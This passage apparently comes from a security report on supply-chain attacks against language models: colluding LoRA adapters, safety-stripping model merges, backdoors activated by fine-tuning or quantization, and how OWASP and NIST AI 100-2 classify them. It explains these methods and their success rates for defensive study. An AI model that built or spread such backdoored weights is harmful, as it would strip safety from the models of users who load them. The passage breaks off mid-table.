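An attacker can also split a harmful change across files so that it takes effect only when they are combined. As a toy example, suppose a model stops refusing dangerous requests when some internal score rises above 1. The base model's score is 0, and each of two adapters adds 0.6. The model still refuses with either adapter alone, but loading both raises the score to 1.2 and the model complies. The score stays at 0.6 if the user combines one of them with an unrelated adapter that adds nothing, or loads both at half strength.

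Real models have no single score like this, but their behaviour can change just as abruptly. *Colluding LoRA* (2026) describes a pair of adapters, one that makes a model write like Shakespeare and one that improves its maths. The attacker trains them together so that each adapter does its advertised job and refuses harmful requests when used alone, but once the user has loaded both, the model answers harmful requests in plain language, without a trigger phrase.

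The tests covered safety-trained versions of Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-2B. On AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Qwen with either adapter alone complied with none of the requests. With both, it complied with 91.1% or 100%, depending on which automatic judge assessed the answers. Llama reached 98.2%. Compliance was lower on a harder set of requests, probably because the adapters had been trained on other requests from AdvBench.

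The adapted models scored close to the base models on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and refused at most 3% of harmless requests. The adapters also did their advertised jobs well, so people would have had a reason to download them. Pairing either one with a harmless coding adapter did not trigger the attack.

Two detectors that examine weights failed to identify the colluding adapters. SafeLoRA, which compares an adapter's changes with the direction in which safety training moved the base model, scored them between a harmless and a harmful adapter, with no clear gap. PEFTGuard classified both colluding adapters as benign, though its training data contained nothing like them.

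The remaining option is to test combinations of adapters, but there are far too many for a hub to try. A hub with 10,000 adapters for the same base model would have 49,995,000 pairs, which would take one machine about 95 years to test at a minute per pair. There are also about 167 billion sets of three, and *Colluding LoRA* found that splitting the harmful behaviour among three adapters made each one look even safer.

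Users have much less testing to do, because they need to check only the combination they plan to run. Since this attack needs no trigger phrase, a short test with harmful requests would probably expose it. The attacker also has to persuade someone to load the right adapters together, for example by publishing them as a recommended set.

### The same trick with whole models

In *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked out which change to the weights would remove a model's safety behaviour, then divided that change between two complete models so that merging them would recombine the two parts. The table shows the share of AdvBench requests that drew a harmful answer, first for the original models and then for the altered ones.

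| | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model alone | 3.1% → 26.3% | 1.0% → 23.3% | 25.0% → 23.1% |
| Second model alone | 8.1% → 29.0% | 1.9% → 3.1% | 21.9% → 26.2% |
| The two merged | 1.9% → 71.9% | 3.1% → 81.0% | 24.0% → 85.4% |

The merged models are clearly dangerous, but the separate models are less harmless than the title suggests. Three of the six gave harmful answers over 20 percentage points more often than the originals. They also lost general ability. The first Mistral model's MMLU score fell from 64.1% to 48.1%, and the first Llama 3 model's from 65.6% to 57.1%. Comparing these files with the originals would have given good reason to look further, whereas the harmful behaviour of the colluding adapters was much better hidden.

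The merge settings affect how harmful the merged model is, as in the toy example. When Li, Zhang and colleagues applied only 40% of the combined changes, the merged Llama 3 model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, compared with 81% at full strength. When they gave one Mistral model nine times the weight of the other, the rate fell to 46.9%. They searched for the settings that produced the most harm unless they had fixed them in advance, so the figures in the table are close to a worst case.

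A defence called safety-aware merging uses examples of safe behaviour to choose how much of each model to include. When tested, it gave nearly all the weight to one model and almost none to the other. This avoids reassembling the harmful change, but the user no longer gets a merged model.

### Harm that appears after the user's own fine-tuning

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch your steps*, built models that turn harmful when somebody fine-tunes them on harmless data. Before publishing a model, the attacker repeatedly simulates a short round of fine-tuning and adjusts the starting weights so that the harmful behaviour appears afterwards. Other parts of the training keep that behaviour from appearing in the published model before it is fine-tuned. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's data or knowledge of its subject.

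One test used a specially prepared version of Llama-3.2-3B that answered 3.1% of harmful requests, slightly fewer than the original model's 4.4%. After fine-tuning on maths problems, the prepared version answered 94.7%. The original model answered 24.2% after the same fine-tuning, which is the fairer baseline because harmless fine-tuning often weakens safety training anyway.

In another test, a version of Phi-2 mentioned McDonald's in 0.3% of its answers before fine-tuning and in 65.3% after fine-tuning on the maths data. Fine-tuning it on general instructions did not activate the behaviour, probably because that data directly trained the model to give normal answers.

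The preparation lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score on a maths test from 68.5% to 56.4%, and on a coding test from 56.7% to 42.7%. Its MMLU score fell by less than half a point.

Gloaguen and colleagues call the attack robust to the user's choices, but their own figures suggest it is fairly sensitive to them. They fine-tuned an attacked Llama-3.2-1B on medical questions in several ways and counted how often it mentioned McDonald's:

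| How the user fine-tunes | Answers that mention McDonald's |
|---|---|
| Standard settings, all weights | 43.6% |
| Five times as many steps | 31.1% |
| Learning rate raised gradually at the start | 17.4% to 18.8% |
| LoRA instead of all weights | 8.8% |
| One fifth of the learning rate | 4.8% |
| Twice the learning rate | 0.6% |
| SGD, a simpler training algorithm | 0.4% |

The LoRA result matters most in practice, because adapters now outnumber ordinary fine-tuned models on Hugging Face. Even so, an attacker who publishes a popular model doesn't need every user to activate the harmful behaviour. Gloaguen and colleagues tested only models of up to three billion weights, because the repeated simulations needed to prepare the attack take a lot of compute.

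Their main advice is to test the model's safety again after fine-tuning. The harmful behaviour appears within a few hundred steps, so a user could catch it early, but many would miss it if they tested only the skill they had been training. A check that takes less compute is to quantize the model or add random noise to its weights, since either can trigger the hidden behaviour without fine-tuning. Noise is therefore a risky general defence, because it can disable some attacks that are activated by compression but trigger this one.

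*Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) studies backdoors that the attacker plants before release and that are meant to keep working after the user has trained the model on clean data, then on coding and maths. These backdoors already work in the published file, but the attacker has to get a trigger into the input, whereas in the attack by Gloaguen and colleagues fine-tuning itself is the trigger.

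### Which file is malicious, and who combines the files

The table sets out what someone would need to know to classify each attack.

| Case | Malicious file | Can a test of that file alone reveal the harm? | Who completes the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored adapter | the adapter | yes, if the tester finds the trigger or something close to it | the user, who loads it on a trusted base model |
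| Backdoored model in a merge | one of the merged models | yes, if the tester finds the trigger | whoever merges the models |
| Colluding adapters | all the adapters in the set | no, because each refuses harmful requests on its own | the user, who loads them together |
| Whole models that share the harm | all the altered models | partly, because some are already less safe | whoever merges the models |
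| Attack activated by fine-tuning | the published model | not by ordinary tests, though noise or quantization may expose it | the user, who trains it on harmless data |

In every row, the person who completes the attack is honest and follows normal practice, but this is not true of every attack that involves merging. In *LoRATK*, the attacker merges before publication and the victim only downloads a backdoored adapter, so the attack belongs in the top row.

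As with GGUF files, someone can pass on the harm without knowing it. If a user merges a backdoored model with two clean ones and uploads the result, the next user can trace the backdoor to its source only if the uploader listed the models they merged.

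## Where does the OWASP Top 10 put these attacks?

OWASP treats a malicious adapter, a bad merge or an edited model mainly as a supply chain problem, and its 2025 edition discusses all three under LLM03:2025 Supply Chain. The next entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, deals almost entirely with training data, despite its title. Neither entry mentions quantization or pruning.

The 2026 edition moved both entries down a place, so supply chain is now LLM04:2026 and poisoning is LLM05:2026.

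### Adapters, merges and edited weights in LLM03:2025

OWASP's "supply chain" entry is broad, covering everything from outdated software to unclear licences, but some of its most specific wording concerns adapters. It warns that a malicious LoRA adapter can compromise the base model, either when people merge the adapter into a model in a shared workspace or when serving software such as vLLM downloads it and applies it to an already deployed model. The entry therefore covers a backdoored adapter whether the operator merges it into the weights or keeps it separate.

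Two scenarios involve adapters. In one, a compromised supplier provides an adapter that somebody merges into a model on Hugging Face. In the other, an attacker infiltrates a supplier and corrupts an adapter meant for a model that runs on the user's device. The supplier's good reputation doesn't protect the user in that case, because the supplier doesn't know about the change.

OWASP's infiltration scenario mixes up two dangers, malicious weights and malicious code. It says the altered adapter contains "hidden vulnerabilities and malicious code", which can activate while the model runs and manipulate its output. But an adapter's matrices contain only numbers, which can make a model mention Amazon or let a prompt injection through but can't run a program on the user's computer. Malicious code is a danger of the file format, since some formats can hold instructions that run when somebody loads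 the file. A malware scanner may find such code, but it would find nothing wrong with the weights of any adapter described in the previous section.

OWASP says less about merging. It warns that attackers can exploit shared merging and conversion services to put vulnerabilities into models, and that merging "can be exploited to bypass reviews", but it doesn't explain how. It may mean that reviewers approve the separate models and nobody checks the merged one. That would describe the attack by Li, Zhang and colleagues, who divided a harmful change between two models. OWASP also calls merging very popular because merged models topped a public leaderboard, although merges account for very few downloads.

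In OWASP's only scenario about a merging service, an attacker uses the service to inject malware. In *Merge Hijacking*, by contrast, the attacker only supplies one of the models, and the software adds the weights correctly. OWASP mentions merging, but a backdoor inherited this way falls under its more general warning that pre-trained models can contain hidden backdoors that a repository's safety evaluations have missed.

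Colluding adapters fit the entry poorly for similar reasons. They meet its description, because the attacker built each of them to compromise the base model. But OWASP writes about "a malicious LoRA adapter" in the singular, and each colluding adapter refuses harmful requests when used alone. Someone relying on the entry would have no reason to suspect that two adapters that pass every test separately could be dangerous when combined.

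LLM03:2025 also covers direct changes to a finished model. OWASP says a vulnerable model can result from poisoned datasets or from "direct model tampering", and gives ROME as an example of the latter. ROME (rank-one model editing) changes a chosen fact in a model by adding a small correction to one of its weight matrices. The correction is one column of numbers multiplied by one row, the same form as a rank-1 LoRA adapter. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, that takes only 8,192 numbers.

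An edit and an adapter therefore differ little mathematically. The correction is an adapter if the attacker publishes it as a separate file, and tampering if the attacker adds it to the weights and publishes the whole model. OWASP covers both in LLM03:2025.

### PoisonGPT and the conversion bot

Two of OWASP's scenarios about altered models are based on demonstrations by security companies. The first is PoisonGPT, a model that Mithril Security edited to spread false news and then uploaded to Hugging Face. OWASP reports that the edits got past Hugging Face's safety features. Mithril Security called the model "lobotomized", and OWASP gives "lobotomisation" as another name for ROME.

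PoisonGPT shows why OWASP doubts that inspecting models helps much. OWASP describes them as "binary black boxes", meaning that a reviewer can't read billions of weights line by line as they could an open program's source code. An edit aimed at one fact should also leave most other answers unchanged, so a general test would probably miss it unless the test included a question about that fact.

The other demonstration, by the security company HiddenLayer, targeted a service that converts models on Hugging Face from an older file format to Safetensors. The older files often use pickle, Python's built-in way of saving objects, which can include code that runs when the file is loaded. Safetensors files are safer to open because they hold only the weights and some descriptive labels. But a service normally has to load a pickle file to convert it, so any malicious code in the file can run on the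 service's machine. An attacker who takes over the service this way can tamper with other people's models as it converts them. OWASP cites HiddenLayer's work as proof that an attacker can use such a service to inject malware into a publicly available model.

OWASP twice writes "conversation" in this part of the entry where it evidently means "conversion", so the text appears to warn about chatbots and a reader could easily miss the point. The reference list, which includes HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* and a scanner for the conversion bot, makes the meaning clear.

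OWASP calls both demonstrations actual attacks, but the companies carried them out to expose a weakness. They show that the methods work on a real hub, but they are not evidence that criminals use them. The table sorts the scenarios that involve an altered model by the evidence OWASP gives for each.

| Scenario in LLM03:2025 | What the attacker changes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonGPT | weights, directly | demonstration by Mithril Security |
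| Model tuned for insurance work, with its safety features removed and hidden triggers added | weights, by fine-tuning | none given |
| Adapter from a compromised supplier, merged on Hugging Face | an adapter | none given |
| Adapter corrupted by someone who infiltrated the supplier | an adapter | none given |
| Merging or conversion service used to inject malware | a public model | demonstration by HiddenLayer, of conversion only |
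| Fake copy of WizardLM, published after the original was withdrawn | the whole model | none given |
| Mobile app repackaged with a tampered model | the app's model | an attack that affected 116 Google Play apps, all using predictive AI |

The entry's other real incidents mostly involve ordinary software. In one, model developers downloaded a compromised component of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library. In another, known as ShadowRay, attackers targeted the Ray framework, which many companies use to manage their AI infrastructure. So there is good evidence of supply chain attacks in general, but OWASP cites no case of anyone using a malicious adapter or a merge against a real victim.

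### What "model" means in LLM04:2025

LLM04:2025 has "model" in its title, but OWASP defines only data poisoning in the entry. Data poisoning is the manipulation of pre-training, fine-tuning or embedding data to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors or biases. Pre-training is the first stage, when a model learns from general text, and embedding turns text into lists of numbers that software can compare. All five of the entry's example vulnerabilities involve unsafe data or content getting into the system.

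OWASP also covers malware and backdoors in two short passages. Models from public repositories can carry malware, for example in pickle files, which OWASP describes as a risk "beyond data poisoning". Poisoning can also create a backdoor that leaves the model's behaviour unchanged until a trigger appears, which makes the backdoor hard to find by testing. In the last of the five scenarios, an attacker uses such a backdoor to get around a login check, steal data or run hidden commands.

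The entry doesn't mention adapters, merging or direct weight editing, but it lists PoisonGPT as a reference, as does LLM03:2025. Mithril Security created PoisonGPT by editing the weights and didn't need to touch any training data, so it doesn't meet the entry's only definition of poisoning. A reader who follows the reference could reasonably conclude that OWASP classifies weight editing as poisoning, although the text about it is in the supply chain entry.

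OWASP says in its supply chain entry, LLM03:2025, that LLM04:2025 discusses some of the same risks and that LLM03:2025 focuses on their supply chain side. It also includes a poisoned public dataset among the supply chain scenarios. Many attacks can therefore go under either heading.

Which OWASP entry covers a backdoored adapter can depend on how the attacker added the backdoor. LLM04:2025 covers the poisoned training examples behind Lelle's security-filter adapter, but not the arithmetic that *LoRATK* uses to add a backdoor to other people's adapters. A user who downloaded such an adapter would find it hard to tell which method the attacker had used, and only LLM03:2025 would clearly apply.

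### Where compression-activated attacks fit

Neither entry describes a model that becomes harmful when someone compresses it. The best match is the warning in LLM03:2025 about pre-trained models with hidden malicious features that safety evaluations have missed. A full-precision model prepared by the method of Egashira and colleagues fits every part of that description, because it comes from a third party, hides a harmful behaviour and passes tests. On the four-level scale, the attack falls under a general definition.

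OWASP's LLM04:2025 describes backdoors that result from poisoning, and its definition of poisoning requires manipulated data. It refers to "a certain trigger" without requiring the trigger to be a phrase, so quantization could count as one. Attackers do train their own copy of the model on harmful examples, but LLM04:2025 doesn't cover the later step that hides the behaviour until somebody compresses the model.

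The conversion that HiddenLayer attacked is a different operation from quantization, although the warning about conversion services can seem to cover both because people often speak of "converting" a model to GGUF when they quantize it. Changing a model's file format to Safetensors should leave each weight as it was, so anyone can check the result by comparing the weights before and after. Quantization changes nearly all the weights, so a simple comparison can't distinguish normal rounding from tampering.

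OWASP also assumes that someone has exploited the service. That would describe a hijacked quantization service, and comes close to describing a dishonest uploader who alters a model while quantizing it, but not an honest volunteer who unknowingly quantizes a malicious model.

The disguised adapter built by Li, Zhu and colleagues is easier to place. The OWASP entry describes this kind of attack, in which users load a malicious LoRA adapter on a trusted base model, though it doesn't mention that the harm depends on quantization. The attack by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which the user's own fine-tuning activates the harm, falls under the general warning about hidden features. It differs from OWASP's scenario about a dataset that creates a backdoor during fine-tuning, because that dataset is poisoned, whereas the users in this attack fine-tune on harmless data.

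OWASP surprisingly leaves quantization out of its discussion of models that run on phones and other devices, even though quantization is one of the main ways to make a model small enough for them. It mentions compromised manufacturing, operating system weaknesses and attackers who repackage apps with tampered models, but not the possibility that the developer's own compression could activate malicious behavior hidden in the model.

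The other eight entries in the 2025 edition don't fit these attacks any better, because none is about changing weights. Going by OWASP's summaries, they cover the text that goes into a running model, the information and errors that come out, the actions the model can take and the resources it uses. They can still describe the consequences of an attack. In Liu and Yan's banking test, a quantized agent copied private account values into a payment. A company would probably record that under LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency, the entry for models with too much power to act. If a quantized model wrote insecure code and an application ran it unchecked, the company might choose LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling. Neither label would help anyone trace the attack to the full-precision file where it began.

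### Did anything move in the 2026 edition?

OWASP dates the new edition 3 August 2026 on its website. However, Eric (2026) noted in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, a guide in Chinese, that on 12 August OWASP's main page for the list still presented the 2025 entries as the latest, with the old wording and numbers.

This section's account of the new wording relies on summaries by the trade press and security companies. The most detailed is *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* by HackerDNA, a company that teaches security testing and checked the titles and rankings against OWASP's own repository. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) and Mend.io's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, both from security vendors, focus on what changed. SC Media produced its article in partnership with OWASP. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* is the only one of the five that puts adapters under poisoning.

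| Account | What supply chain includes | What poisoning includes |
|---|---|---|
| SC Media | third-party models, training data, adapters, model artifacts | effects only: manipulated recommendations and business decisions |
| HackerDNA | third-party models, datasets, LoRA adapters, conversion pipelines, serving software | corrupted data or model artifacts |
| Invicti | "artifact-trust failure" | "fine-tuning subversion" |
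| Mend.io | no details | fine-tuning subversion |
| Cyber Security News | compromised base models, unsafe file formats, rogue registries | contaminated datasets, "fine-tuning lures", adapter compromise |

Adapters almost certainly stayed in the supply chain entry. SC Media and HackerDNA both list them there, and OWASP was involved in the SC Media article. Cyber Security News is weak evidence because its table of the ten risks doesn't match its text. The table puts output handling sixth and unbounded consumption tenth, but the text correctly reports that output handling fell to tenth and unbounded consumption rose four places. The table also swaps the numbers of supply chain and poisoning.

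OWASP may still mention adapters under poisoning, since the same attack can appear in both entries. Adapters are made by fine-tuning, so "fine-tuning subversion" might well include one that an attacker has trained to misbehave. Neither Invicti nor Mend.io explains the phrase, but both write that the poisoning entry "absorbs" or "absorbed" it, which suggests that OWASP brought in material from elsewhere. One possible source is the 2025 supply chain scenario in which an attacker fine-tunes a popular model to remove its safety features. If so, OWASP moved an attack on the model itself from supply chain to poisoning and left adapters under supply chain.

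HackerDNA's description suggests that the poisoning entry has also broadened to cover tampering with the model itself. It defines poisoning as corrupting "data or model artifacts" so that the harmful behaviour is built into the model before anyone runs it, whereas the 2025 definition covered only data. If this paraphrase is close to OWASP's text, the definition now covers PoisonGPT, which already appears in the literature on poisoning, and any full-precision model that an attacker has prepared to become harmful when quantized.

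HackerDNA also reports a new warning in the supply chain entry about ONNX, a file format that stores a model's weights and the sequence of calculations it performs. An attacker can hide a backdoor in that sequence without changing the weights. The 2025 entry covered changed weights and malicious files, so the new warning would extend OWASP's coverage of tampering to a model's structure.

None of the five accounts mentions quantization or merging. The closest mention is "conversion pipelines" in HackerDNA's list. These omissions are only weak evidence that OWASP left the two topics out, since most of the summaries give each entry no more than a few sentences, and merging was in the 2025 text. But a heading or scenario about quantization would have been new, and the accounts that set out to describe what changed would probably have mentioned it. Until someone points to a passage that names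 compression-activated attacks, the safest assumption is that they still fall under a general definition.

### How OWASP ranks the ten risks

According to ReversingLabs, a software security company, every edition of the OWASP Top 10 before 2026 relied on practitioners' judgement about which risks mattered most. For 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. It built classifiers to read the records, 6,639 of which (86%) had enough detail to sort. The practitioners' vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

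The project leaders gave the vote most of the weight because the list is meant to express a consensus, and they didn't want one noisy year of data to override it. According to ReversingLabs, they think giving the incident data a quarter of the weight is enough to move an entry by a tier when the vote and the data are far apart. The clearest example is misinformation, which rose from ninth to seventh because it was near the top in the incident data, although practitioners ranked it near the bottom.

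Under this weighting, strong enough concern among practitioners could make up for the lack of recorded incidents for an attack known only from laboratories. As a made-up example, suppose each risk got one score out of 100 from the vote and another from the incident data. A risk that scored 60 on both would total 60. A risk with no recorded incidents would need 80 from the voters to match it, because 0.75 × 80 = 60.

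Prompt injection had a similar disadvantage, a low incident count. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that it would have dropped out of the top ten on that count alone, yet it stayed first. The magazine quotes OWASP's explanation for the low count: "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database".

That explanation doesn't work for compression-activated attacks, because few users test for them. Such an attack might instead go unrecorded because vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in software, and a harmful set of weights can run on software with no flaws. Users also expect a quantized model to be slightly worse than the original, so they may blame bad answers on ordinary rounding. It is equally possible that nobody has tried such an attack outside a laboratory, and the incident data isn't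 enough to tell these explanations apart.

The vote has a different limitation, which is that laboratory results enter the ranking only if voters have heard of them and take them seriously. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, says the vote records what practitioners are worried about, while the incident data records what has caused real harm. A practitioner who works all day on prompt injection may never have come across a paper about rounding intervals.

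But the ranking sets only the order of the broad categories and doesn't directly affect which attacks appear in each. In 2025, OWASP included malicious adapters without citing any incidents, and included conversion services on the basis of one published demonstration. A shortage of real cases therefore can't fully explain why the 2025 text omits quantization.

Timing may explain part of it. The cover of the 2025 edition, reproduced by Eric, is dated 18 November 2024. Egashira and colleagues published their first attack on quantized LLMs that year, and *BadMerging* and the first version of *LoRATK* also came out then, so research on all three operations was new. Timing was a much weaker explanation by August 2026, because researchers had extended the quantization attacks to GGUF and published a separate attack for pruning.

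Mend.io notes that OWASP chose to widen existing categories in the new edition instead of adding new ones, which probably made a separate entry less likely. Because the list is limited to ten, OWASP would also have to drop or combine entries to add one. Naming the attack would be a much smaller change. OWASP could add quantization to the examples of hidden features in pre-trained models, with a sentence advising readers to test the compressed file as well as the original.

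## Where does NIST AI 100-2 put these attacks?

NIST AI 100-2 names the quantization attack, which OWASP's 2025 edition does not. Near the end, it warns that quantizing a full-precision LLM that looks safe can produce a harmful one, and it cites the research. The warning has no identifier and appears well away from the attack classes. The closest numbered class is model poisoning (NISTAML.051), which is also the closest class for malicious adapters and backdoored merges.

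### Two stages and the gap between them

NIST AI 100-2 sorts attacks by whether they occur during training or deployment. During training, the attacker may control some of the data, its labels, the model's parameters or the training code, and NIST calls the resulting attacks poisoning. For generative AI, training includes both pre-training and fine-tuning. During deployment, the attacker works mainly through the model's inputs, for example with an altered image or a prompt injection.

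Compression and merging belong to neither stage, because they change the weights after training and before anyone gives the model an input. NIST comes closest to covering them in a diagram of how companies adopt an LLM. The company chooses a model, fine-tunes it, evaluates it, and then optimizes it for inference, meaning everyday use. Quantization is one of the main ways to do that. The company therefore evaluates the model before the step that could activate hidden behaviour, but NIST doesn't connect any attack with that step.

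The scheme can still place most of these attacks because it classifies them by what the attacker does. Someone who prepares a model to turn harmful when quantized finishes the work during training, so this is a training-time attack no matter who quantizes the model later. NIST also recognises delayed harm, noting that an availability attack can begin in training although its effects usually appear in deployment. However, the scheme has no category for the non-malicious step, such as quantization, that makes the harm appear.

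A dishonest quantizer is harder to place because they alter a finished model. NIST defines poisoning broadly as an attack during the training stage, but also writes that model poisoning attacks try to "directly modify the trained ML model". The second definition fits the dishonest quantizer. It also fits PoisonGPT, whose makers edited the weights of a finished model, and most of what OWASP calls direct model tampering.

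### What the attacker controls

NIST also classifies attacks by what the attacker can control. It lists six capabilities for predictive AI and four for generative AI.

| The attacker controls | Predictive AI | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | listed | listed |
| Labels on the training data | listed | – |
| The model's parameters ("model control") | listed | listed |
| Source code of the learning algorithm | listed | – |
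| Test inputs | listed | – |
| Queries to the model | listed | listed |
| Documents and web pages that the model reads | – | listed |

Model control means slightly different things for predictive and generative AI. With predictive AI, the attacker inserts a trigger into the model or sends malicious updates in federated learning, in which many participants train copies of a model and a server combines their changes. With generative AI, the attacker modifies the parameters through a public fine-tuning service, or directly if the weights are openly available. Anyone who can download an open model therefore has this capability.

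The attacks on compressed, merged and adapted models all depend on the capability NIST calls model control, at least over the file that the attacker publishes. Editing one fact, planting a trigger phrase and preparing weights for rounding all require this same access, so classifying attacks by capability doesn't separate them. The attacks differ in what the victim does next, which is not one of NIST's criteria.

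NIST's remaining criterion, the attacker's knowledge, has a similar limit. It covers how much the attacker knows about the training data, architecture and training settings. Someone who publishes a malicious model already knows all this. But they may not know which quantization format or merging multiplier the victim will choose, and that choice can determine whether the attack works, as it did for the translation models of Dardini and colleagues.

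An attacker with model control can also remove a model's refusals or other built-in safety measures, which NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention. NIST places it under misuse in its diagram of attacks on generative AI but gives it no identifier in the index. The attacker usually wants the altered model for their own use, whereas in model poisoning someone else ends up with it.

The same adapter file can fall on either side of that line. If someone trains an adapter to stop a model refusing and runs it themselves, that is fine-tuning circumvention. If they publish it as a maths adapter, it poisons the model of anyone who loads it. The colluding adapters are an even clearer case. Someone who loads both to get answers to dangerous questions is evading the model's restrictions, while someone who loads both only to get better maths answers in the style of Shakespeare is a victim.

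One of the three papers that NIST cites on fine-tuning circumvention, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), concerns users who unintentionally weaken a model's safety. This is the closest NIST comes to the attack by Gloaguen and colleagues, in which harmless fine-tuning activates behaviour that somebody hid in the model beforehand. However, the loss of safety that Qi and colleagues describe is a side effect of the fine-tuning itself.

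### Model poisoning has three identifiers

NIST's index lists model poisoning four times, under three different numbers.

| Type of AI | Heading | Model poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Availability Violations (NISTAML.01) | NISTAML.011 |
| Predictive | Integrity Violations (NISTAML.02) | NISTAML.026 |
| Predictive | Supply Chain Attacks (NISTAML.05) | NISTAML.051 |
| Generative | Supply Chain Attacks (NISTAML.05) | NISTAML.051 |

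For LLMs, NIST therefore treats model poisoning as a type of supply chain attack. OWASP lists the two separately, so a reader has to decide which entry covers a malicious adapter. With NIST's numbering, the reader doesn't have to choose, because anything under .051 is also under .05.

The arrangement works less well when there is no supplier. If an employee edits the weights of an image classifier on the company's own server, the attack is classified as an integrity violation, NISTAML.026. If the same employee edits an LLM's weights, the index has only the supply chain number for the attack, although it didn't involve a supply chain.

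The index also hides what the attacker wants. An attacker can use quantization to violate any of the four properties that NIST lists for generative AI, as the experiments on LLMs show:

| What the model does once quantized | What this violates |
|---|---|
| Refuses harmless requests | availability |
| Writes insecure code | integrity |
| Copies private account values into a payment | privacy |
| Answers harmful requests | restrictions on misuse |

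The supply chain heading keeps together one technique that would be split across four headings if NIST filed these results strictly by goal. NIST's diagram of generative attacks has no supply chain heading and shows model poisoning among the attacker's goals instead. NIST discusses data poisoning in the supply chain section, but the index lists it only under availability and integrity.

Anyone who cites these numbers should also check for corrections, because the web page for the report by Vassilev and colleagues has a note dated 3 June 2025 about an error on page x. NIST intends to deal with it in a future revision. Page x contains the whole index for predictive AI and the start of the one for generative AI.

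### Federated learning, the nearest thing to merging

Most of what NIST writes about model poisoning concerns federated learning, where a server adds up weighted changes from several participants in a way that closely resembles a merge. An attacker who controls one participant has to enlarge its change to offset the averaging. If ten participants count equally, the server divides each change by ten, so an attacker who wants to move a weight by 0.04 has to send a change of 0.4. NIST calls this "model boosting". LoBAM and *Merge Hijacking* amplify a backdoor's changes for the same reason.

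Merging differs from federated learning in that it happens only once. In federated learning, participants send changes repeatedly, and Vassilev and colleagues note that most backdoors fade if the malicious participants stop taking part. After a merge, there is no further honest training to weaken the backdoor unless the user fine-tunes the result. NIST doesn't compare the two, so a reader interested in merging would have little reason to look in a passage on federated learning.

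The passage on supply chain poisoning of predictive models covers cases in which suppliers provide "models or components of the model", and an adapter could well count as a component. But NIST writes that these are poisoned "with malicious code", which repeats the confusion in OWASP's adapter scenario, because harmful weights contain no code. NIST's example is the Dropout Attack, which targets the training process rather than a finished model. An adversary tampers with the random choices that training software makes when it temporarily switches off parts of a network, which makes the model worse at recognising certain classes.

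NIST discusses changes to a model's structure under backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.021 and .023), where it calls them "architectural backdoor attacks" and associates them with companies that outsource training. An attack that edits a finished model could therefore fall under model poisoning for changing the weights and under backdoor poisoning for changing the sequence of calculations.

### Three sentences on malicious models

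NIST covers model poisoning in generative AI in Section 3.2.2, a three-sentence entry. Developers often build on third-party models, and attackers can exploit this by offering "maliciously designed models", such as pre-trained ones that enable backdoor or targeted poisoning. The attacker has to control the original model, but researchers have found backdoors that persist after the user fine-tunes it or gives it further safety training.

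A full-precision model prepared to turn harmful when quantized is maliciously designed, but it matches neither of NIST's examples. Under NIST's definitions, a backdoor responds to a pattern in the input, and targeted poisoning affects a small number of chosen inputs. The quantized models that kept mentioning McDonald's needed no such pattern and weren't limited to chosen inputs. NIST introduces its examples with "such as", so the attack still falls under the general definition. The quantized agents built by Liu and Yan fit the backdoor example better, because they required a phrase in the input as well as quantization.

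The last of the three sentences is the most relevant because it covers what happens to a malicious model after somebody changes it. NIST cites *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020) and *Sleeper Agents* (2024) there. In both papers, the backdoor is already active in the published model, and the danger is that later training fails to remove it. In a compression-activated attack, by contrast, compressing the published model switches the malicious behaviour on.

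Someone testing the published file who had read only section 3.2.2 would reasonably search for hidden triggers and would not think to quantize the model first.

The sentence fits merges better. In *Merge Hijacking*, the malicious model contains the backdoor from the start, and the backdoor survives merging. NIST would need to add only a few words to list merging alongside fine-tuning and safety training.

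### Section 4.2.4, "Quantized Models"

NIST discusses quantization in a separate section of two short paragraphs, in the chapter on challenges. It describes quantization as a way to run models on phones and other small devices by rounding both the weights and the intermediate results of the calculation. It says the technique is common in predictive AI and increasingly common in generative AI.

Most of the rest is about weaknesses that arise without anyone planting them. A quantized model inherits the original's vulnerabilities and gains new ones, because rounding errors can grow as they pass through the network. This makes the model less robust, so an attacker can more easily fool it with a slightly altered input. NIST reports that some countermeasures exist for predictive models but that researchers have studied the effects on generative models less thoroughly. It advises organisations to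 keep monitoring the quantized models they deploy.

Only the final sentence concerns a deliberate attack. It cites *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2024) for the finding that attackers can exploit common quantization methods to produce a harmful model whose full-precision version "appears benign". Users may then unknowingly deploy the harmful version.

That summary is accurate, but it leaves out who does the quantizing. In the experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the user activates the attack by downloading the full-precision model and quantizing it at home. Without that detail, a reader could easily imagine an attacker who quantizes a good model badly and uploads the result, and might conclude that quantizing at home is safe.

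The position of the "Quantized Models" section makes it easy to miss. The chapters on attacks don't direct readers to it, although an earlier chapter directs them to the section before it, on models that combine text and images. Two sections before "Quantized Models", in Section 4.2.2 on supply chain challenges, NIST warns that organisations may be unable to audit a model's weights as they would open-source software, but doesn't mention quantization.

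On the four-level scale, NIST names the quantization attack in the text but gives it no identifier of its own. NIST could have added one without changing the main headings, since it already numbers some very specific techniques, such as NISTAML.017 for a hidden prompt that makes a model waste time on background tasks. A company that records threats by number would have to enter the quantization attack as NISTAML.051, which would leave out the most important detail, the role of quantization.

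### What the chapters say about the other operations

A search of NIST's chapters for the other operations finds very little, and none of it concerns attacks like those in the previous sections.

| Term | Where it appears | In what role |
|---|---|---|
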